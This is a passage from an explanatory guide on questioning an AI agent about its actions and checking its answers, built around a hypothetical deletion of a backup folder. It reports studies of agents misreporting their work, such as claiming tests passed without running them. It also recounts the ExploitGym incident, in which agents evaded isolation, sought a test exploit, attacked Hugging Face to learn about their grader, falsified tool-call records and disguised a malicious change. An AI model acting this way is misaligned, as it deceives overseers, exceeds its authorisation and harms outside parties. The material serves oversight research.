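The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even perfect explanations could not have produced a gain of 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen3-32B, this randomness limited the highest possible gain to 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%.

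Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

These results look much better than those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found that explanations from their untrained models did not help predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the effects the explanations confidently described were often wrong. The tasks may explain the difference. A patient's record has a handful of features, and an explanation can identify which of them counted, whereas CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. The deletion at step 41 is more like the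 CHIVE cases, so the agent's explanation may be less useful than Mayne and colleagues' figures suggest.

Human readers seem to gain more confidence than accuracy from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of that answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. The study was small and GPT-4 is now old, but the gap between the gains in confidence and accuracy is large enough to be a concern.

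An investigator can check for the same effect in her own case. Before running the edits, she asks two colleagues to predict the results and shows only one of them the agent's explanation. If that colleague is more certain but no more accurate, the investigator has some reason to distrust the explanation's persuasiveness, though one pair of colleagues is weak evidence.

### Does the agent know more than an outsider?

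Mayne and colleagues also claim that models have privileged access to their own reasons. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped predictors less in every family tested, lowering NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Access to a private reasoning trace might explain part of this, but the Gemma 3 models' own explanations also helped more than the substitutes, and those models do not produce such traces.

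The comparison puts the outside model at a disadvantage, though. That model explained an answer it had reached itself, possibly for different reasons than the target model, and it had not studied the target, whose explanation it replaced. A fairer test would let the outside model learn how the target behaves.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. They trained the first model to predict properties of its own short answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. They trained the second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better on new tasks, it must be using something that those examples do not supply. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its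 own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a property of its own answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the property. That would fit their finding that models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories. This mechanism would also limit what an agent could predict about a run of 90 steps.

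Later experiments disagree:

| Source | What the models had to do | What the outsider had learned about the target | Target's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a property of a short answer | Examples of its behaviour | 17 points for Llama 3.1 70B over GPT-4o |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Say whether an edit would change a behaviour | The same training data as the target | None |
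| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Judge whether an answer involved lying, cheating or bias | The same training data as the target | 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain an answer | Nothing | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They note that Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction when the question was whether a hint had influenced an answer. But Belinda Li and colleagues did find one on that question, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that depends on details of the experiment. Or a model may first have to learn how it generally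 behaves before it can use any internal signal, and this learning takes more data when the behaviours are varied.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the largest advantage in the table. The paper describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen case of misconduct as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

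The two outside models in that experiment may have been weak comparisons. They scored 0.684 and 0.647 after training, while another outside model, without that training, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The training data may have suited Qwen but done little for the others, or even made them worse. When the observer and the untrained model could both reason before answering, they scored 0.823 and 0.822. The researchers think the change in answer format explains most of the observer's drop, but the near-tie still weakens the case that the observer has special knowledge. They also say the observer might have learned to model the assistant's behaviour without reading its internal states.

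An investigator will usually question an agent that has had no such training. The ordinary Qwen assistant scored 0.776 on the researchers' questions, worse than the untrained outsider.

Even if a model predicts itself better than other models do, introspection might not be the reason. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in how well they predict each other simply because their training or design differs. Other researchers have argued that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Jack Lindsey reviews this dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but he does not think these results show that a model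 is aware of its own processing.

In the case of the deleted folder, the agent could be the best available judge of how agents like it tend to behave and still be unable to look back at what produced that deletion. Training does not clearly change this. Zeng and colleagues trained three families of models to answer questions about their own behaviour more accurately, but could not consistently trace the gains to privileged access.

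The investigator can run a small version of the comparison herself. She writes 20 yes-or-no questions about edits to the backup run, asks both the agent and an outside model with the same readable transcript, and then reruns the agent with each edit to check their answers. There will be other questions she can't test, perhaps because they concern a tool the company has since replaced. If the outside model was right as often as the agent on the 20, she has no reason to prefer the agent's answers to the questions she can't test.

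## Asking how confident the agent was

Question 9 of the schedule is "How sure were you, from 0 to 100%, that nobody needed the folder?" If the agent answers 90%, the investigator can't tell from this one number whether the agent was right to be so sure, or whether it would have said 90% before it deleted anything.

### What the number is about

If someone tells the agent about the lost backups before asking how confident it was, the agent will answer knowing the outcome. People who know an outcome are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see it as more predictable than they would have beforehand. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for this bias in language models, but nobody appears to have measured how much it distorts an agent's account of its own earlier confidence.

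Confidence can also change before anyone knows the outcome. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that an early choice made with low confidence, such as picking the wrong tool, can leave an agent highly confident in a wrong result. The backup agent may have had doubts at step 41 and none at step 90, because by then the disk had plenty of free space.

An agent's confidence in an action also differs from its confidence in its explanation of that action, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. If the agent says "I was 90% sure the folder was unused," the investigator can check the server to see whether the folder was unused. "I am 90% sure I deleted it because of the note" is a claim about the agent itself, so she needs reruns without the note to test it. In the choice blindness experiment, people were about as certain when they explained choices they had never made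 as when they explained real ones. The measurements below all concern whether a task succeeded, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent's confidence in its explanations is justified.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent states 90% confidence for each of ten decisions and gets six right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. With more decisions, researchers usually group the answers by stated confidence and average the absolute gaps, so that overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

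The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(cᵢ - yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of decisions, cᵢ is the confidence in decision i as a number from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0. In the example, each right decision adds (0.9 - 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 - 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the score is 0.33. If the agent had said 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24.

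Saying 60% every time is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten decisions to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right decisions than to wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence stated for six right and four wrong decisions | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
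|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% for the right ones, 90% for the wrong ones | 33 points | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The agent in the last row is the most overconfident of the three, but it would be the most useful to an investigator who had noticed that a 90% from it was a warning sign.

### Confidence stated after a task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put a question much like question 9 to agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on the 165 questions of the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100,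 with the full history of its run in context. The researchers prompted it to consider points such as whether it had met any errors, but didn't tell it whether it had succeeded.

Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But on τ-bench all the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, by a modest amount.

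Discrimination improved in newer models on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench it was weak. When Rabanser and colleagues set aside the tasks with the lowest confidence, most models' accuracy on the rest rose no more than if they had set tasks aside at random. This matters because an investigator is usually examining one bad decision, and an agent can be right about how often it succeeds without being able to tell which of its decisions went wrong. People who supervise agents seem to have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they were about as confident when they missed a hidden defect in an agent's code as when they caught it.

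The scores also depend on the answer key being correct. If it is wrong, an agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest, and the agents looked much better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set.

### Estimates before, during and after

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected confidence estimates at several points in 100 difficult software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The estimates came from separate copies of the model that did the work. Before the task, a copy saw the task description and could read the code. During the task, a copy saw the run so far. Afterwards, a copy saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).

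| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

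Estimates during the task fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the fall isn't a sign of good judgement. Once a copy saw a finished patch, its confidence was high again. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the task had a Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the score of about 0.23 it would have got by estimating 35% every time.

Estimates made before the task were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made after it for all three models (AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example), although the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another copy, which saw the patch, found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but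 the patch failed.

Telling copies to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but they may just have lowered all their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad patches, so an investigator could get the same benefit by lowering them all herself. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, which suggests that they had found real problems, but with only 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

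In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) questioned the agent itself as it worked. They had ten models attempt 499 tasks from the easier SWE-bench Verified and asked for a confidence estimate after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell in the other experiment. The two results need not conflict, since the models and tasks were different. An agent may also be more confident about its work while doing it than a separate copy that reads the same work.

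Other experiments make this explanation more plausible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model's confidence in its first answer rose by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could see that it had given that answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rates, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. According to the paper, the confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities.

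An agent's confidence may also depend on where it got its information. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for finding evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. An old note on a server could have the same effect, since it also gives the agent something to cite.

### Does the agent act on its stated confidence?

An agent's stated confidence could be unrelated to how it makes decisions. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine coding jobs in a row, each with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. For each job, the model estimated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. Its choices were roughly those of someone who believed the estimates and disliked risk. The models did poorly mainly because their estimates were too high.

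The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites contrary evidence from a study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties for error made abstaining the best choice.

An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on tasks that were impossible or too poorly specified to complete. One task asked it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but there were only 26 in which it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result. So if the backup agent deleted the folder but says it was only 50% sure the folder was unused, the deletion doesn't show that its answer is false.

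### When the agent's assessment contradicts its action

Suppose copies of the backup agent say, when asked just after step 41, that the deletion was probably unjustified. The investigator knows that the agent's assessments of its own work are right 92% of the time. A constructed example by Agolli shows why relying on that figure to accept this assessment could mislead her.

In the example, an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable evaluator has warned it against every one. Only 100 rest on sound reasoning. To decide which to keep, the agent uses an internal signal that is usually present when its reasoning was sound. When the agent assesses itself, it has no access to that signal and relies on a different clue.

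| What the agent does | What its self-assessment concludes | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Justified | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Gives it up | Justified | 2 | 19 |
| Gives it up | Unjustified | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, only 20 more than if it rejected every conclusion. Letting it overrule the agent changes the result only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The agent tends to keep conclusions when its reasoning was sound, so these disagreements include a large share of the self-assessment's mistakes.

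Agolli concludes that the disputed cases should be checked rather than automatically withdrawn. Suppose that reporting a sound conclusion adds one point, reporting an unsound one subtracts a point, and checking a conclusion first subtracts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 without checks scores 13 points, and withdrawing them all scores zero. Checking all 101 and reporting only the sound ones scores 36.8.

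These numbers are invented, and no study has shown that a current system has the kind of signal the example requires. But some evidence suggests that models' internal states carry information that their stated confidence misses. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (AUROC of 0.85 against 0.74). In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that agents' internal states predicted success better than the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. They tested three small models and did not compare the predictions with the models' stated confidence.

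The investigator needs to know how often the agent's doubts proved right in earlier cases where it had acted and then expressed doubt. The agent's overall accuracy could be much higher or lower than that rate.

### Getting an answer that can be scored

To find out how confident the agent was when it acted, the investigator should restart copies from just before step 41 and ask them how confident they are, as a percentage, before they do anything. She can ask other copies just after step 41, and a third group after telling them what the folder contained. If the average is 70% before the deletion and 90% just after it, acting has probably raised the agent's confidence. If the third group says it had been only 40% sure, knowing the outcome is distorting its answers.

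Question 9 is too vague to score because it doesn't say who might need the folder or when. A better version is "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that no program has written to this folder in the past 30 days?" The investigator can inspect the server to find out whether any program has. Because the question hints at the file dates, she should ask it only of copies that she won't ask for reasons. She should also ask it about several folders so that the backup folder doesn't stand out.

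An interviewer needs to ask separately how confident the agent is in its explanation, for example with "What is the probability that you would have deleted the folder if the note had not mentioned it?" The interviewer can then score the answer by rerunning the agent with that sentence removed from the note. If the agent says 10% and 16 of 20 copies still delete the folder, it was badly wrong about its reasons, even if it was right about the folder.

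Asking 40 copies about the same folder gives a steadier average, but the answers still concern only one folder with one right answer. To measure calibration, the investigator needs many different decisions, including ones that turned out well, because every confident answer will look overconfident if she collects only incidents.

Ten decisions are too few to correct an agent's stated confidence precisely. If an agent states 90% confidence in each of ten decisions and gets six right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 right out of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%, and an interviewer could reasonably read the agent's "90%" as roughly 60% for similar decisions. That correction may not apply to deleting the only recent backups if most of the 100 decisions were routine clean-up jobs.

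## Checking the answers against logs and reasoning traces

Many of the agent's answers are about what it read, did or wrote. An investigator can check those against the action log and the reasoning trace without rerunning anything.

### What each record can settle

| Question about the backup run | Action log | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent list the folder's contents? | Yes, at step 23 | Not needed |
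| Did the recent file dates reach the agent? | Yes, in the result of step 23 | Not needed |
| Did the agent notice the dates? | Can't show this | Shows it only if the agent wrote about them |
| Did the agent consider archiving the folder? | Shows it only if the agent tried to | Shows it only if the agent wrote about it |
| Did the note cause the deletion? | Can't show this | Shows only what the agent wrote about the note |

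The log settles most questions about what the agent did. It shows what information reached the agent, but not whether the agent used it. The reasoning trace is better evidence of what the agent believed than a later interview answer, because the agent wrote the trace before it knew the outcome and before anyone questioned it.

Neither record by itself shows what caused the deletion. The log records only the order of events, and the trace may leave out the deciding influence, as in the planted-cue experiments.

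Even a genuine log entry can mislead an investigator if it omits important information. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same tool results in two wordings, one of which left out an important disclosure. When the disclosure was missing, agents claimed more than the results justified, and models that checked their answers against the same incomplete wording often approved them. In most cases the checkers reversed their verdicts once they saw the fuller wording. An investigator who reads only what the agent read can therefore make the same mistake.

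### Agents' summaries compared with their logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. Each report is the agent's last message to its user. Nobody had asked the agent to explain itself, so the results apply to unprompted summaries, and interview answers could be better or worse.

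They first measured omission, the share of actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 - (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and its report contains four claims. Three claims each refer to a different call and the fourth refers to none, so omission is 1 - 3/20 = 0.85. In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of actions on average.

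The high omission rate is less serious than it sounds, partly because the matching rule let each claim refer to only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a report of median length on a session of median length could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. "I deleted eleven old log files" would count as a reference to one deletion, with the other ten omitted. Few users would also want a summary that mentions every directory the agent opened.

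Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. Compared with the logs, these lists had an average F1 score of 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. This measure also penalises short reports.

A sparse report is a weak warning sign, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Omission matters more when the software has compacted the run and the agent has to answer an interviewer from its own summary, because the summary will leave out most of what the agent did.

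### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. To find out whether reports resemble the plan more than the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of six types of action, such as read, write and execute. They then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the report and each of the others, which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The repair index is:

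repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report - LCS(report, log) / length of report

For example, an agent on another clean-up job plans to look through a folder, write a list of files to keep, and then run the deletion. It never writes the list, but says in its report that it did.

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, execute, execute |
| Report | read, write, execute |

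All three items in the report appear in order in the plan, but only two of them, read and execute, appear in order in the log. The repair index is 3/3 - 2/3, or about 0.33. The index is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index tended to rise as the agent's actions departed further from its plan, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.548.

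Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, including anything the report shares with it, so the index can't be above zero. The index can rise higher as the departures grow. The positive median when departures were large is more informative, because nothing in the definitions requires it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer that the agents meant to mislead anyone. A model that uses its plan as an outline for its summary would produce the same pattern.

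An investigator should read the agent's answers alongside its plan. If the agent says it checked the file dates before deleting a folder, and the check appears in its plan but not in the log, the plan is a likely source of the claim.

### A judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how many claims in the reports were false. Simple rules could match a claim to the log if it named a file or a command, but for about half the claims they needed a language model to decide whether anything in the log supported them. They tested this model by hand-coding 99 of the claims it had judged, without looking at its verdicts.

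| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. But the judge accepted 67% of the claims and the hand coder accepted 36%, and at those rates they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.556 - 0.455) / (1 - 0.455) = 0.185

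When the judge and the hand coder disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coder rejected and rejected only seven that the hand coder accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims had no support. The hand coding doesn't provide a better overall figure, because its sample contained only claims that the rules couldn't match.

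The hand-coded examples are still useful. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for other developers to review), but its log contains only commands that inspected existing work.

### Claims to have finished or checked

According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the problem is usually that an agent did take a real action but claims a broader outcome than the action supports. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors, but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked. The log therefore proves that the agent ran the linter, but not that the linter found no errors.

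Estimates of how often agents overstate their checking vary widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports unsupported claims of verification in 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another. An AI assistant that could see the overall results reviewed those runs, so the count may not be reliable. The tasks also differed, and a long list of files gives an agent more opportunities to skip something.

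*Knowing When to Stop* treats a claim to have verified the work as supported only if a relevant check came after the last change to the code, and an investigator can apply the same rule. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running the tests or inspecting the finished file as a check, but not a statement that the result "looks correct". If the backup agent says it verified that the deletion had freed enough space, the log should contain a disk reading after step 41.

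Admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where the agent admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as about 13%.

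### What agents say they usually do

An agent may also answer a question about one event with a claim about its habits, such as "I always tell the user when I make a mistake." The log of one run could refute that claim but couldn't establish it.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared such claims with records of many runs. The researchers asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 habits and told them to describe their typical behaviour, not the ideal. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in varying order. The researchers then compared the answers with what the models did on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, for a simulated user. Another model labelled the behaviour in each run. In a test, its labels matched those of the majority of three people about 84% of the time.

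A model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random choices. But the answers also matched other models' behaviour on 48.7%, so on average the models showed almost no special knowledge of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's models did no better when they predicted their own behaviour. Two exceptions were Claude Opus 5, whose answers matched its own behaviour 24.7 percentage points more often than they matched other models' behaviour, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers matched its own 11.4 points less often.

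| Behaviour | Share of answers that chose it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when the user points out a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Explains that requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Applies the user's requirements to some versions of its work but not others | 67.9% | 27.4% |
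| Presents its first result without a visible check | 75.7% | 59.6% |

A gap between the two columns isn't necessarily an error, because a model that admits its mistakes 60% of the time should choose that option every time when asked what it typically does. But openly admitting a mistake was the most frequent answer, or tied for most frequent, for all 14 models, and it was the most common behaviour for only one of them.

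The models could have been describing a good assistant instead of themselves, but that would explain only the first three rows. In the last two, they attributed unflattering habits to themselves more often than they showed them. Song and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a general bias towards desirable answers. Still, a model's confident description of a habit can badly overstate or understate it. If the backup agent says that it always checks file dates before deleting anything, the investigator should look at its logs from other clean-up jobs.

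### Reading a reasoning trace

Investigators often have little reasoning to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 670 of their 5,851 sessions. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored summaries.

A full trace can also be hard to interpret. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can tell from a model's deliberation what it will decide. Google's Gemma 3 27B considered dilemmas such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's analysis, then recommended either the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers took equal numbers of traces that ended each way and cut them off before any sentence that revealed the decision. The reader was another model, Gemini 3 Flash, run with three different prompts.

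The readers were right about 97% of the traces that ended in an honest recommendation and 53% of those that ended in a deceptive one. Their predictions of deception were still strong evidence of it, so Yuan and colleagues understate what the readers could tell when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Given 100 traces of each kind, the readers would predict deception for 56 and be right about 53. They would predict honesty for the other 144 and be wrong about 47, which makes those predictions weak evidence of honesty.

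Many of the traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, so the decision could come as a surprise after almost a thousand words. An investigator already knows the decision and doesn't need to predict it, but she could still struggle to explain it. If the backup agent carefully weighs the risk of deleting the folder and then deletes it without further explanation, its trace would show that it considered the risk, but not why it went ahead anyway.

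The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with agents. Gemma 3 has no special training in producing reasoning traces, and it was giving advice, not acting on a server.

### An investigation that had only records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

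They couldn't interview the main model, an unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. But they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

The reasoning explained behaviour that would have been baffling in a log of actions alone. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. They could have submitted those answers for a perfect score, but held back because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, but OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read transcripts.

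The traces also show what the agents knew about the limits of their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If that agent had later told an interviewer that it thought the attack was allowed, its trace would have contradicted that claim.

The records had gaps, however. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They revised their account substantially after receiving a larger set. To estimate how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events across agents.

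About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of tool calls, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. An agent may therefore be able to alter its log, so an investigator should compare the log with separate evidence, such as the state of the server or the cloud provider's records.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words and symbols long, so Wijk and colleagues had analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Kraishan and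 Jitkajornwanich's judge was also too generous to agents, so investigators who use AI readers should watch for leniency in particular.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an especially awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it. The investigators didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also say they could not have covered so much material in six days without it.

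The analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 had written about wanting information on the grader or access to it, and 89 about wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. Even if the classifications are correct, they cover only the reasons that agents wrote down. Nobody reran the agents without those reasons to see whether they would still have joined.

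### Marking an answer claim by claim

An interview answer usually mixes claims that the records can settle with claims that they can't. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that ties every claim to a type of evidence and an exact place in the record. An investigator can follow a similar procedure by hand:

1. Split the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own. "I listed the folder and confirmed that it was unused" contains two.
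2. Identify the record that could settle each claim and find the relevant step before deciding whether the claim is true.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or untestable from the records.
4. Give the claim and the cited passage to a second reader who hasn't seen the interview, and ask whether the passage supports everything in the claim.

Suppose the backup agent gives this answer: "I read a note saying the folder was no longer in use, and I listed the folder's contents, which confirmed this. My supervisor, who knew about the recent files, approved the deletion. I considered archiving the folder, but I deleted it because of the note."

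| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a note saying the folder was no longer in use | The log, step 12 | Supported |
| It listed the folder's contents | The log, step 23 | Supported |
| The listing confirmed that the folder was unused | The result of step 23 shows files from the previous night | Contradicted |
| The supervisor approved the deletion | The reply at step 39 | Supported |
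| The supervisor knew about the recent files | The request at step 38 doesn't mention them, but the engineer could have known from elsewhere | Untestable |
| The agent considered archiving the folder | The reasoning trace before step 41 | Supported if the trace mentions archiving, otherwise untestable |
| The note convinced the agent to delete the folder | Neither record can show this | Untestable |

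Missing evidence means different things in a log and a reasoning trace. If the agent says that it listed the folder and a complete log contains no such command, the log contradicts it. If the agent says that it considered archiving and the trace doesn't mention this, the claim is untestable, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its choice. The log supports a claim *not* to have done something, such as "I didn't open any of the files", only to the extent that the log is complete.

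"Untestable" means only that the records can't confirm or refute an answer. The investigator can also ask the engineer what he knew about the files and restart the agent without the note to see whether it still deletes the folder.

She shouldn't combine the marks into a single score. The supported claims are mostly easy ones that anyone could have copied from the transcript, while the contradicted claim about the listing may be the most important thing the agent said. She can learn more by looking at each type of claim separately. If an agent is always right about its actions but often wrong about what they established, its reports of its actions are still useful.

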